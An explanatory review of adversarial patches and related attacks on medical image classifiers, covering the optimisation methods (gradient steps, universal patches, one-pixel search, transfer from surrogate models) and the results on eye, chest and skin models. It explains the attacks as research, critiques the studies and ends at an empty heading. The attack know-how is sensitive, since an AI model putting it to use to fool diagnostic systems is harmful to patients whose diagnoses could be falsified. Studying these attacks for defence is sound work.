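# Adversarial patches in medical imaging

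## What an adversarial patch is and how it differs from a change to the whole image

An adversarial patch is a small pattern, computed by optimisation, that makes an image classifier give a wrong output when it appears somewhere in the image. An attacker can paste it into a stored file, or print it and put it in front of the camera. Patches are one type of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples has studied changes to every pixel of the image that are too small to see. A patch completely overwrites one small area and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

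Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced adversarial patches in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), using a printed sticker that caused a classifier to output the label "toaster". In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues tested both patches and changes to the whole image on classifiers for eye, chest and skin images. Either kind of attack could reduce accuracy to nearly zero.

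### Pixels, probabilities and gradients

A medical image classifier takes the pixels of a scan and returns a probability for each diagnosis on its list. To a computer, a greyscale image is a grid of numbers, with 0 for black and 1 for white, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels (a common input size) contains 50,176 numbers. The classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and outputs, say, 0.92 for "benign" and 0.08 for "melanoma". Finlayson and colleagues built their classifiers in the usual way, by taking ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network already trained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet, and training it further on labelled medical images. They trained separate copies for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma.

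Training uses a loss function, L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with parameters θ gives a low probability to the correct label y of an image x. Developers compute the gradient of the loss, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, and changes the pixels to increase the loss. This gradient has one number per pixel. If the number is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening the pixel does. One backward pass through the network computes all 50,176 numbers, so the attacker doesn't have to test pixels one at a time.

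### A small change everywhere

In a full-image perturbation every pixel may move, but none by more than a fixed amount ε. The usual notation is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the left-hand side stands for the largest change to any single pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This method uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel changes by the full allowance, ε, up or down, however little it affects the network's output. In the method's best-known demonstration, an ε of 0.007 changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. After GoogLeNet rescales the pixels, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

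A single large step goes wrong if the gradient changes direction along the way, so later attackers took many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent, the standard test:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

At each step the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current image xₜ and moves every pixel by a small step α. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss, which means it increases the loss itself. Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients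 would seldom find a much higher loss. This is a conjecture, though they supported it with many experiments.

Finlayson and colleagues ran twenty such steps on their medical images with ε = 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about five brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. They judged the results imperceptible. The attack's practical drawback is that it fits the perturbation to one particular image, so the attacker must get hold of the file after the camera or scanner produces it and before the classifier receives it.

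### A large change in one place

A patch attack puts its limit on area. Let m be a mask, a grid of the same size as the image with 1 inside the chosen region and 0 everywhere else, and let p be the pattern. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Outside the region the original image survives untouched. Inside it the original pixels are gone and p has taken their place, with no ε to hold it near what was there before. If the result has to be an ordinary image file, p must still stay between black and white, and that is the only restriction on its values. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), a recent paper on defences, uses the same definition: the attacker may alter a restricted region arbitrarily and put it anywhere, and the defender does not know its size.

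An attacker could fit p to a single image with the gradient method above, ignoring every pixel outside the mask. Brown and colleagues wanted a universal patch, which is one pattern that works on many images, including images the attacker has never seen.

Their training goes as follows. The attacker picks a target class ŷ, such as "toaster", and starts from some initial pattern p. The program then draws three things at random: a photograph x from a training set, a location l in that photograph, and a transformation t, which rotates and rescales the patch. An operator A(p, x, l, t) applies the transformation to the patch and pastes the outcome into the photograph at that location. The network classifies the composite and returns a probability for "toaster". Since pasting is itself simple arithmetic, the gradient can run back through it to the pixels of the patch, and the program shifts those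 pixels slightly in the direction that raises the toaster probability. Then it draws a new photograph, a new location and a new transformation, and repeats. Written as one objective:

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The E stands for the average over all the random draws, and the method depends on it. A pixel arrangement that works only on one photograph at one angle adds little to the average, so training favors arrangements that work on most backgrounds and at most angles. The averaging technique, expectation over transformation, came from Athalye and colleagues, who had used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that classifiers labeled as a rifle. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) explains that physical attacks need a technique like this because ordinary adversarial noise loses its effect when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes. This rule has exceptions, since Brown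 and colleagues cite earlier work in which printed full-image attacks still worked after some changes in lighting and orientation.

Brown and colleagues tested patches of many sizes against five ImageNet networks, placing each at random positions on 400 photographs. As a control they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which was much less effective than the computed pattern. By a later group's reading of the results, a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases, even with full access to the networks, and a patch disguised as an innocent design needed about 35%. The patch also worked when printed as a sticker. VGG16, one of the networks used to compute it, gave a photograph of a banana on a table a 97% probability of "banana", but gave 99% to "toaster" once the sticker was on the table. The patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when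 it filled a significant part of the picture.

### Patches that stay clear of the object

In *LaVAN* (short for "localized and visible adversarial noise"), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) studied how small a patch could be if nobody had to print it. They used squares of 42 × 42 pixels in images of 299 × 299, about 2% of the area, and placed them away from the main object so that they hid nothing a person needs to recognise the picture. They also changed the objective so that each step raised the score of the target class and lowered the score of whichever class currently ranked highest.

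In their first experiment, they fitted each patch to one image and one position, and allowed pixel values outside the range possible in a real image. The network reached at least 90% confidence in the chosen wrong class in 79% of attempts (elsewhere the paper gives 75 out of 100), and it stopped predicting the original class in 98%. Moving a patch by a single pixel brought the original answer back with high confidence.

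They then trained on random images and random positions, much as Brown and colleagues had done, which removed the brittleness. With pixel values kept within the normal range, the universal patches made the target class the top answer in 74.1% of trials on new images, and the correct class was no longer the top answer in 78.9%. All of these tests used the same network that the patches were trained on.

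The two groups disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues thought that a network trained to give one label per photograph learns to pick out the most salient item, and that a patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues checked this by computing which pixel changes would restore the correct label. If the network had been responding only to the patch, most of those changes should have fallen inside it. Often at least as much of the change fell outside, and in some images very little fell inside. This counts against salience as a complete explanation, although the smallest changes that restore the label need not show what caused the error. The more important point for medicine is that a patch does not have to cover the lesion to work.

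Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) later measured the effect of size more thoroughly in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasting ready-made universal patches all over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of images the model gets wrong with the patch, counting only those it got right without it. Against ResNet-50, one patch at random positions succeeded on 39% of images when it covered 5% of the area, and on 19% when it covered 1.25%. An attacker who can search each image for the worst position does much better. At least one position worked in 84% of images when the patch covered 5% of the area, and in 69% when it covered only 0.2%.

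Newer architectures are also vulnerable. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) is a vision transformer built to resist several patches at once, but four patches, each covering 1% of the image, still reduced its accuracy from 79.8% to 46.3%.

### Comparing the two budgets

A simplified calculation helps explain why a change of five grey levels can have the same effect as covering part of the image. The classifier in this example multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights all have the same size w, half of them positive and half negative, scattered without regard to the image.

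If every pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale image moves by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the score, each pixel adds 0.02w. There are 50,176 pixels, so the score rises by about 1,004w. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in general form, showing that if each of n pixels changes by ε and the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε·m·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays just as faint.

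The size of the shift depends on the direction of each small change. If each pixel went up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical shift would be only about 4.5w, roughly 224 times smaller than when an attacker chooses each direction. The effect of ordinary noise is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do with changes of the same size.

A patch has to produce the same total of 1,004w with fewer pixels. A pixel of brightness v can rise by 1 − v or fall by v. With the weights split evenly between positive and negative, pixels can change by an average of 0.5 in the direction needed. The patch therefore needs 1,004 ÷ 0.5, or about 2,007 pixels, which is 4% of the image, or roughly a 45 × 45 square. This percentage doesn't depend on the size of the image, because it is 0.02 divided by 0.5.

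Deep networks are not linear, and the example compares budgets without predicting success rates. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of the linear explanation, in which networks behaved less linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial version than along a random line. This is the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The example also leaves out that a universal patch must work on images it was not fitted to, and that a printed patch must still work when captured by a camera.

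### The limiting case of one pixel

Changing a single pixel sometimes fools a real network, though it should have almost no effect on the toy classifier. There, one pixel can shift the score by at most w, about a thousandth of the shift from the faint full-image change.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, described their method as changing a few pixels by any amount, whereas the usual attack changes many pixels by a limited amount. Each candidate attack consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. Differential evolution, a search procedure, keeps a population of candidates, combines them into new ones and retains whichever version does more damage. It uses no gradients, only the probabilities that the network returns. The attack changed the label of 16.04% of ImageNet photographs at 227 × 227 pixels, and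 of 22.6% to 35.2% of the 32 × 32 thumbnails in the standard CIFAR-10 test set, depending on the network. One pixel is about 0.1% of a thumbnail and 0.002% of the larger image. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, likewise conclude from 32 studies that low resolution makes networks more vulnerable, and they criticise the field for relying too heavily on toy benchmarks.

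The medical results are uneven. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked a publicly available breast cancer detector that looks for dividing cells in 64 × 64 pixel tiles of microscope slides. They report success rates of 91% for making the detector miss dividing cells and 84% for making it report ones that weren't there. Both rates exclude searches that stalled at the start. Across all the tiles tried, the attack made the detector miss dividing cells in 3,407 of 5,343 cases (64%) and falsely report them in 173 of 80,725 (0.2%). The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate dividing cells with large dark blobs, which one pixel cannot imitate.

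In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023) tested attacks on several kinds of image at 224 × 224 pixels. Changing one pixel made the model label normal chest X-rays as pneumonia in 64% of attempts, but never made it label pneumonia as normal. The model already tended to over-diagnose pneumonia. Without an attack, it found every case but recognised only 65% of normal images. On a different chest dataset, where the model recognised 95% of normal images, the success rate for making it label normal images as diseased fell to 21%. Making it label diseased images as normal worked in 4% of pneumonia cases and 1.5% of COVID-19 cases.

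For skin lesions, the success rate ranged from 4% for ordinary moles to 80% for dermatofibroma, a benign growth that the model already classified poorly. Of 100 melanoma images, 16 changed label, 15 of them to something benign, but the model missed 44% of melanomas even without an attack. The highest success rates, 85% to 95%, come from chest X-rays that can have several diagnoses at once. For these, Tsai and colleagues counted any change to the set of labels as a success, including the addition of a second finding to a correct first one. A chest physician they interviewed worried only about diseased images being labelled normal, since a false alarm would lead to further examination. Changing one pixel hardly ever caused that error outside the skin images and the X-rays with several diagnoses.

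One-pixel attacks thus exploit a real weakness, but they work inconsistently and are a poor proxy for other attacks. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

### Four properties that vary separately

Both patches and perturbations can vary in how visible they are and in whether they work on many images or only one, although the word "patch" tends to suggest a conspicuous sticker that works anywhere, and "perturbation" invisible noise made for a single image.

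Whether a change is confined or spread out depends only on which pixels it alters, not on how visible it is. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) describes a method that applies ordinary ε-limited noise inside a mask, so the change is both confined and faint. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, also made a confined change hard to notice, but they kept the unlimited pixel values of a patch and shaped the pattern around what human vision tends to miss. They report that it also evaded several automatic patch detectors.

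A local change can also do harm without being computed against the model. In *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022) embedded a digital watermark, a hidden code that protects the authenticity of image files, in one area of MRI, CT and X-ray images. The watermarking method uses no information about the classifier, yet on CT scans it cut accuracy by almost 50% at its most damaging settings. Those settings came from a broad search, so everyday watermarks may do much less harm.

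Both patches and whole-image changes can be universal or made for a single image. Karmon and colleagues' first patches each worked on only one image, at one position. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier universal perturbation that altered every pixel of any photograph it was added to.

Finally, an attack can be digital, such as an edit to a file, or physical, such as an object in the scene. Patches suit physical attacks because the attacker controls a sticker but not the rest of the view. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) makes roughly this argument. But a physical attack can also change the whole image, for example with a patterned transparent film on the camera lens.

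| Attack | Where it acts | Visible to a person | Made for | Tested as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, Mądry and colleagues | every pixel | no | one image | file |
| Toaster patch, Brown and colleagues | one region | yes | any image | file and printed sticker |
| First patches of Karmon and colleagues | one region | yes | one image, one position | file |
| Later patches of Karmon and colleagues | one region | yes | any image | file |
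| Camouflaged patch, Dutta and Zhang | one region | hardly | one image | file |
| One-pixel attack, Su and colleagues | one pixel | hardly | one image | file |

### What the attacker knows about the model

Any method that relies on a gradient assumes that the attacker can run the target network and see its internals, which makes it a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the internals but has two ways to work around this.

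One method is to query the model many times. Korpihalkola and colleagues sent their tiles to the detector through a web interface and received only a confidence score. The search used 200 candidates and took an average of 44 rounds to hide dividing cells, so a single altered tile could require thousands of queries.

The other way is to attack a surrogate, a model that the attacker owns, and hope that the result also works on the target. This is called transfer. (Karmon and colleagues call their patches "transferable" in the sense that they work across images and positions, and did not claim that they work across models.) Transfer happens because networks with different designs and different training data often make the same mistakes on the same adversarial examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues stressed. It is usually weaker than a direct attack. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments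 on handwritten digits, an ordinary network had an error rate of 89.4% under a direct one-step attack and 40.9% on examples computed on a hardened version of it. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues' hardened network for small colour photographs kept 46% accuracy under direct attack and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks. An attacker can narrow this gap by optimising against several surrogates at once. Brown and colleagues did this for their black-box test, computing a patch on four networks and trying it on a fifth.

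A black-box test is easier when the surrogate closely resembles the target. Finlayson and colleagues trained a second model independently but gave it the same architecture as the first, which is a fairly generous assumption about what an attacker knows. They argued that the assumption suits medicine because nearly all of the most successful published medical classifiers at the time started from one of a few ImageNet networks. They also expected developers to make the architecture public for peer review and approval.

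## Digital patches on eye, chest and skin classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues appear to have been the first to put optimised patches on medical images. They used the method Brown and colleagues had used to train the toaster sticker, but made the target a diagnosis instead of a toaster. They tested both the patches and full-image perturbations on the same three classifiers.

### The three classifiers

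The eye classifier detected diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the small vessels at the back of the eye. It identified "referable" disease, meaning grade 2 or worse, in retinal photographs from a public Kaggle competition. The chest classifier detected pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses, in X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a large public collection. Finlayson and colleagues compared X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" with X-rays labelled "no finding", and left out of the second group anyone who had received both labels at different times. The skin classifier separated malignant from benign melanocytic lesions (roughly, melanomas from moles) in magnified photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC).

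Each classifier was a ResNet-50 with ordinary settings and no special tuning. On unaltered test images, the eye, chest and skin models had accuracies of 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%, and AUROCs of 0.910, 0.937 and 0.858. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the model ranks every pair the wrong way round. The three models performed respectably, though the skin model was the weakest. The well-known systems they imitated had published AUROCs of 0.936 for the eye, 0.90 for the chest and 0.91 to 0.94 for skin, measured on different test images.

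The notes in *adversarial medicine*, the project's code repository, report nearly identical results with Inception, another popular architecture, but give no figures. They also warn of "big problems in these datasets" and advise against trusting the models for anything beyond a proof of concept.

### What the patches did

Finlayson and colleagues trained one patch to make a classifier answer "diseased" and another to make it answer "healthy". Their published patch script, *craft_attack_patch.py*, pastes the "diseased" patch only onto healthy images and the "healthy" patch only onto diseased ones, then pools the results. An accuracy of zero therefore means that each patch worked on every image it was pasted onto.

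Each table cell gives the accuracy, with the AUROC in brackets. The black-box rows show the results when attacks computed on one network were applied to its separately trained counterpart.

| Test | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| Patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |
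| Full-image perturbation, white-box | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| Full-image perturbation, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Control patch made from a real image | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |

Patches and full-image perturbations both succeeded almost always when the attacker had full access to the network. In the black-box setting, patches transferred much better than full-image perturbations on skin images, somewhat better on chest X-rays, and slightly worse on eye images.

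Finlayson and colleagues tested only one perturbation strength and one patch size, and the two were not matched, so their results don't show that patches generally transfer better than full-image perturbations. In a purely linear classifier, changing every pixel by 0.02 has about the same total effect as a patch over 4% of the image, and their patch was about three times that size. A stronger perturbation might have closed the gap on skin images, but it would have become visible.

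Moving the decision threshold could not make the chest model usable under the black-box patch. Its accuracy was 9.7%, and its AUROC of 0.004 means that nearly every healthy image scored as more diseased than nearly every diseased one. Confidence was also a poor warning sign. The eye and skin models were, on average, more confident under the black-box patch (about 97.5%) than on clean images (90.4% and 94.1%). Only the chest model became less confident, dropping from 96.1% to 83.3%.

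Using only one patch would give a different accuracy. In ChestX-ray14, images with no finding outnumber those with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) by about eleven to one. If the "healthy" patch were added to every X-ray and always worked, the model would miss every pneumothorax and still be about 92% accurate.

### The control patch

Pasting anything into a scan might confuse a classifier, because it covers part of the anatomy and adds a kind of object that the network never saw in training. To control for this, Brown and colleagues had pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster. Finlayson and colleagues used a medical equivalent. For each target class, they made a patch from the image that the model rated most typical of that class and pasted it in at the same size with random rotation.

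The optimised patches did far more damage. On eye images, the control lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and left the AUROC at 0.828, so the classifier still worked, though less well. The optimised patch of the same size lowered accuracy to 0.3%. Neither the covered area nor the presence of real diseased tissue in the patch can therefore account for the collapse.

With the control patch, the chest classifier's accuracy was 92.1%, but its AUROC fell to 0.539, which is close to guessing. Because most of the images are healthy, a model that answered "healthy" every time would also score about 92% accuracy. The control patch may therefore have destroyed most of the model's ability to find pneumothorax without this showing in the accuracy.

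With a piece of the most convincing pneumothorax image pasted in as a control, the model mislabelled only 7.9% of all images. Roughly nine-tenths of the images were healthy, so at least nine in ten healthy X-rays must have kept their correct label. The optimised patch changed the label on all the healthy X-rays. The control is much less informative about X-rays that did show a pneumothorax.

The skin classifier was the most fragile of the three. Control patches lowered its accuracy by 20 points and its AUROC to slightly below 0.5. One possible reason is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the disease. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* reports that about half of the benign images in an ISIC dataset contain a coloured patch, while none of the malignant ones do. A network trained on such images could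 learn that a coloured disc means "benign". Nobody has checked whether the 2018 skin model learned this, and the AUROC can't show whether it did, because diseased and healthy images carried different control patches.

The control used by Finlayson and colleagues supports the claim that optimisation adds a great deal to the damage, but it doesn't measure how much of the rest comes from covering the image, from the content of the patch or from the presence of a foreign object. They report no test with a plain grey disc or one filled with random noise, which would have separated these explanations.

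### The size of the patch and what it could hide

The paper gives the size of the patches only as a "scaling parameter" of 0.4. According to a comment in *craft_attack_patch.py*, this is the size of the patch relative to the image, and the mask in the script is a circle. A scale of 0.4 thus means a disc whose diameter is 40% of the image's width. Its share of the area is

π/4 × 0.4² ≈ 0.126

or 12.6%. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels that is a disc about 90 pixels across. It is slightly larger than the 10% that Brown and colleagues' patches needed for reliable success on everyday photographs, and about six times the area of Karmon and colleagues' small squares. Finlayson and colleagues report no smaller sizes, so their experiment can't show how small a medical patch could be.

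A disc that large could hide a lesion. The script places it at a random position in each image, so it should cover the exact centre about 35% of the time. It would always cover part of a centred round mole half as wide as the image, but never more than 64% of it. In a chest X-ray, the sign of a pneumothorax may be a thin rim of air at the edge of one lung, and a disc could cover all of it. Diabetic damage is harder to hide because the small haemorrhages are often scattered across the retina.

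Hiding disease can only explain why a model calls a diseased image healthy, however, as it may reasonably do when the patch covers a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Normal lungs have no disease to hide, yet the other patch made the chest model report a pneumothorax in every image of them. The same reasoning applies to healthy retinas. It applies less clearly to skin, because the benign images also contain a lesion, and covering a harmless mole might remove the features that mark it as harmless.

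When the classifier mistook diseased images for healthy ones, which is the dangerous error, the experiment doesn't fully establish whether the patch outweighed visible evidence of disease or sometimes covered it. Separate results for images in which the patch missed the lesion would have answered this. Karmon and colleagues' results on everyday photographs suggest that a patch doesn't need to cover the object, but they didn't test medical images.

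### No camera and no clinician

Finlayson and colleagues added every patch digitally, to the image file. They pointed out that an attacker could in principle place a universal patch in the scene before the picture is taken, unlike a perturbation fitted to one image, but they didn't print or photograph any patches. They also argued that a printed patch may work more easily in a clinic than on a street, because clinics take images in standard positions and at standard exposures. That is a reasonable expectation for skin photographs, but the experiment didn't test it.

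No clinician looked at the results. The paper describes the full-image perturbations as imperceptible based on the researchers' own inspection. It makes no such claim for the patches, and anyone who opened the file would notice a brightly patterned disc covering an eighth of a retinal photograph. The attack therefore matters most where software reads images that no person sees, or where a person sees the disc and mistakes it for something harmless.

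In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) compared attacked images side by side with the originals. They found that perturbations no stronger than Finlayson and colleagues' were visible on X-rays, though subtle, which gives a reason to doubt informal inspection even for faint changes. They thought a blinded study with medical experts would be the best test, but did not run one.

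*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes an attack that uses an image generator to redraw the X-ray so that the change looks like natural variation. The study also asked clinicians to read the altered images. Their readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the images when they judged only atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but for 73.8% when they judged several diseases at once. In about a quarter of the images judged for several diseases, the attack had therefore changed the clinician's reading as well as the classifier's output. A test without clinicians would have counted these cases as errors by the classifier alone.

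### How much the attacker's own model matters

In the 2018 black-box tests, the surrogate and target models had the same architecture, ImageNet pretraining and medical training images. Bortsova and colleagues measured how much each similarity helps the attack.

They worked with three tasks: referable diabetic retinopathy on the same Kaggle images, fourteen findings on ChestX-ray14, and breast cancer spread in microscope images of lymph nodes. They trained many copies of two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, starting some from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. They also split the patients into two halves so that they could train a surrogate on different patients from the target's. The attacks were full-image perturbations of about two and a half grey levels out of 255, made with the one-step method and with projected gradient descent. The table gives the target's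 average AUROC, so a low number means the attack transferred well.

| Target and surrogate | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both started from ImageNet** | | | |
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Both started from random numbers** | | | |
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
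| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, different patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

As a control, they shuffled the adversarial noise, moving the same pixel changes to random positions. With shuffled noise at this strength, the eye models kept an AUROC of 0.85 and the other models had no measurable drop in performance. The damage came from the arrangement of the noise, much as it came from the optimised pattern in the patch experiment.

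The first attack row is closest to Finlayson and colleagues' set-up, and its eye result is the same total reversal they found. Changing only the architecture raised the eye model's AUROC from 0.00 to 0.24 and the chest model's from 0.31 to 0.50. Among randomly initialized models, training the surrogate on other patients weakened the attack in all three tasks, most on lymph nodes. Both halves of the data came from the same source, so a surrogate trained on another hospital's images would probably do worse. Bortsova and colleagues list the 2018 paper among those that assumed identical data, and its black-box figures are best read as the upper end of what an outside attacker could achieve.

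Eye classifiers remained vulnerable in a further test, though. The target learned from only about 3,900 images, as a small private system might, and the surrogate learned from ten times as many images of other patients. When both models had started from ImageNet and shared an architecture, the attack cut the target's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.13. With different architectures, the AUROC still fell to 0.45, which is worse than guessing. For chest models in the same test, it fell much less, from 0.69 to 0.58 or 0.62.

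Bortsova and colleagues suspect that pre-trained networks keep some of what they learned from everyday photographs and so make similar mistakes. Consistent with this, ImageNet pre-training improved accuracy most on eye images, where attacks also transferred best. It did not improve accuracy on lymph node images, and there it weakened transfer between models trained on the larger datasets. The team advises developers of systems that someone has a motive to manipulate to publish less about the architecture and training data, while still publishing how the system was evaluated, and to consider avoiding standard pre-trained networks. However, without ImageNet pre-training, the eye model's AUROC on clean images fell from 0.94 to 0.86, and from 0.88 to 0.61 with the small training set. That drop in performance would affect every patient, whereas attacks would be rare.

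None of these experiments used a patch. A different architecture and different data would probably weaken patches too, since Finlayson and colleagues' patches were slightly less effective even on a network very similar to the one they were made on. But a universal patch has to work on thousands of images, which may push it towards features that many networks share. The strong transfer on skin is consistent with this. Testing medical patches across architectures would settle the question.

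### Tests since 2025

Few researchers, if any, seem to have repeated the patch experiment on medical classifiers in 2025 or 2026. The 2018 figures describe networks that are now old, and it is largely unknown how a current medical model would respond to an optimised patch. Research on medical attacks has continued, but nearly all of it uses changes other than patches.

*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) also uses chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images, and attacks systems that first convert an image into a sequence of codes. The attacks are again faint changes to the whole image. The test sets contain 128 images of each class, which avoids the class imbalance that makes the older chest accuracies hard to interpret. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single fixed pattern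 that lowers accuracy on microscope images not used to make it. This reusability makes the pattern more like a patch, but it spreads over the image instead of staying in one region.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of how well attacks transfer between networks, testing seven full-image attacks and seven networks on four medical datasets. Combining the gradients of several surrogates raised black-box success from about 81% to 92.3%. These rates are hard to interpret because the researchers used ImageNet networks without training them on the medical images. Such networks will often give the wrong diagnosis before any attack, and the study counts every wrong answer after the attack as a success.

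The recent work closest to the patch experiment is *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It uses a separate network to find the lesion and changes only that area. Each pixel may change only slightly, so this is a local perturbation and not a patch in Brown and colleagues' sense. Li and colleagues computed the changes on each of four architectures and tested them on all four. The average success rate was 89.00% on retinal images divided into two classes, but only 37.44% on skin images divided into benign and malignant. Finlayson and colleagues' black-box patch, by contrast, had left the skin model wrong on more than 98% of images. The comparison is loose because the older attack covered a large area, could change pixels without restriction and used a surrogate that matched its target. Li and colleagues describe training their lesion finder on skin images, so it is unclear how well it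 outlined disease in the eye.

In 2025, Khanal and colleagues used optimised patches in several sizes and numbers, but only on everyday photographs from ImageNet. For X-rays and brain scans, they tested their model on marks already in the images, such as a pacemaker that another classifier had mistaken for a lung mass.

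## Pen marks and stickers on the skin

For *Physical Attacks in Dermoscopy* (2019), Kügler, Bucher and colleagues drew on people's skin rather than editing image files as Finlayson and colleagues did. They photographed moles through a dermatoscope, the lit magnifier that dermatologists hold against the skin, then added dots or lines beside the moles and photographed them again. They did not optimise the marks against any model, so the experiment gives an idea of how much damage is possible without an algorithm to design the marks.

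### Dots and lines beside real moles

The team collected 51 images of clean skin and 111 of marked skin from eight participants, using seven types of mark. These images form the PADv1 dataset. The team ran them through 25 networks built on five architectures. They did not tailor the marks to any network or examine any network's internals, so an attacker who knew nothing about the target could have done the same.

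Kügler and colleagues used two measures. The first is susceptibility:

susceptibility = (accuracy on marked images ÷ accuracy on clean images) − 1

The relative change in accuracy is 0 if the marks make no difference and −1 if they leave no correct answers. The average was −0.308, a relative loss of 30.8%. With that loss, a network with 80% accuracy on clean images would have about 55% on marked ones (0.80 × 0.692).

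The second measure, robustness, is the share of predictions that stay the same after marking, whether right or wrong. It averaged 0.50, so half of the predictions changed. Accuracy fell by a relative 30.8%, which is at most 30.8 percentage points, so roughly a fifth or more of the predictions must have changed without adding to the net loss. Either a wrong prediction became right and offset a new error, or one wrong prediction replaced another.

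Robustness ranged from 0.29 for red acrylic dots to 0.77 for black pen dots. Both kinds of dot were close to the mole, so distance is unlikely to explain the gap. The colour or the paint itself may have mattered, but comparing these two marks can't separate their effects.

The sample was small, with about 16 photographs for each type of mark if the team spread the marks evenly. Testing 25 networks on the same photographs shows how much networks differ, but it doesn't add moles or patients. A share near one half, measured on 16 images, has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and more if several moles belong to one person. The gap between 0.29 and 0.77 is probably too wide to be due to chance, but the order of the types in between is much less certain.

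Each marked image in the pen experiment was also a new photograph, taken with slightly different pressure, angle and focus, and the study describes no repeat photograph of unmarked skin. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) reports that every architecture tested was brittle when given several photographs of the same lesions. Some of the changed predictions may therefore be due to differences between the photographs rather than the pen marks.

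The pictures with black dots were also new photographs, and 77% of their predictions stayed the same. If the moles in each group were comparable, taking a new photograph changed at most about 23% of predictions. With red dots, 71% of predictions changed, so most of those changes must have come from the dots.

None of the moles was a suspected melanoma, so the errors were false alarms or confusions between harmless conditions. The study therefore can't show whether a pen mark would make a network miss a cancer. Few researchers, if any, seem to have repeated the experiment on people's skin. In later studies, researchers have mostly pasted marks into image files, which lets them test images of cancers as well.

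### The stickers in the ISIC archive

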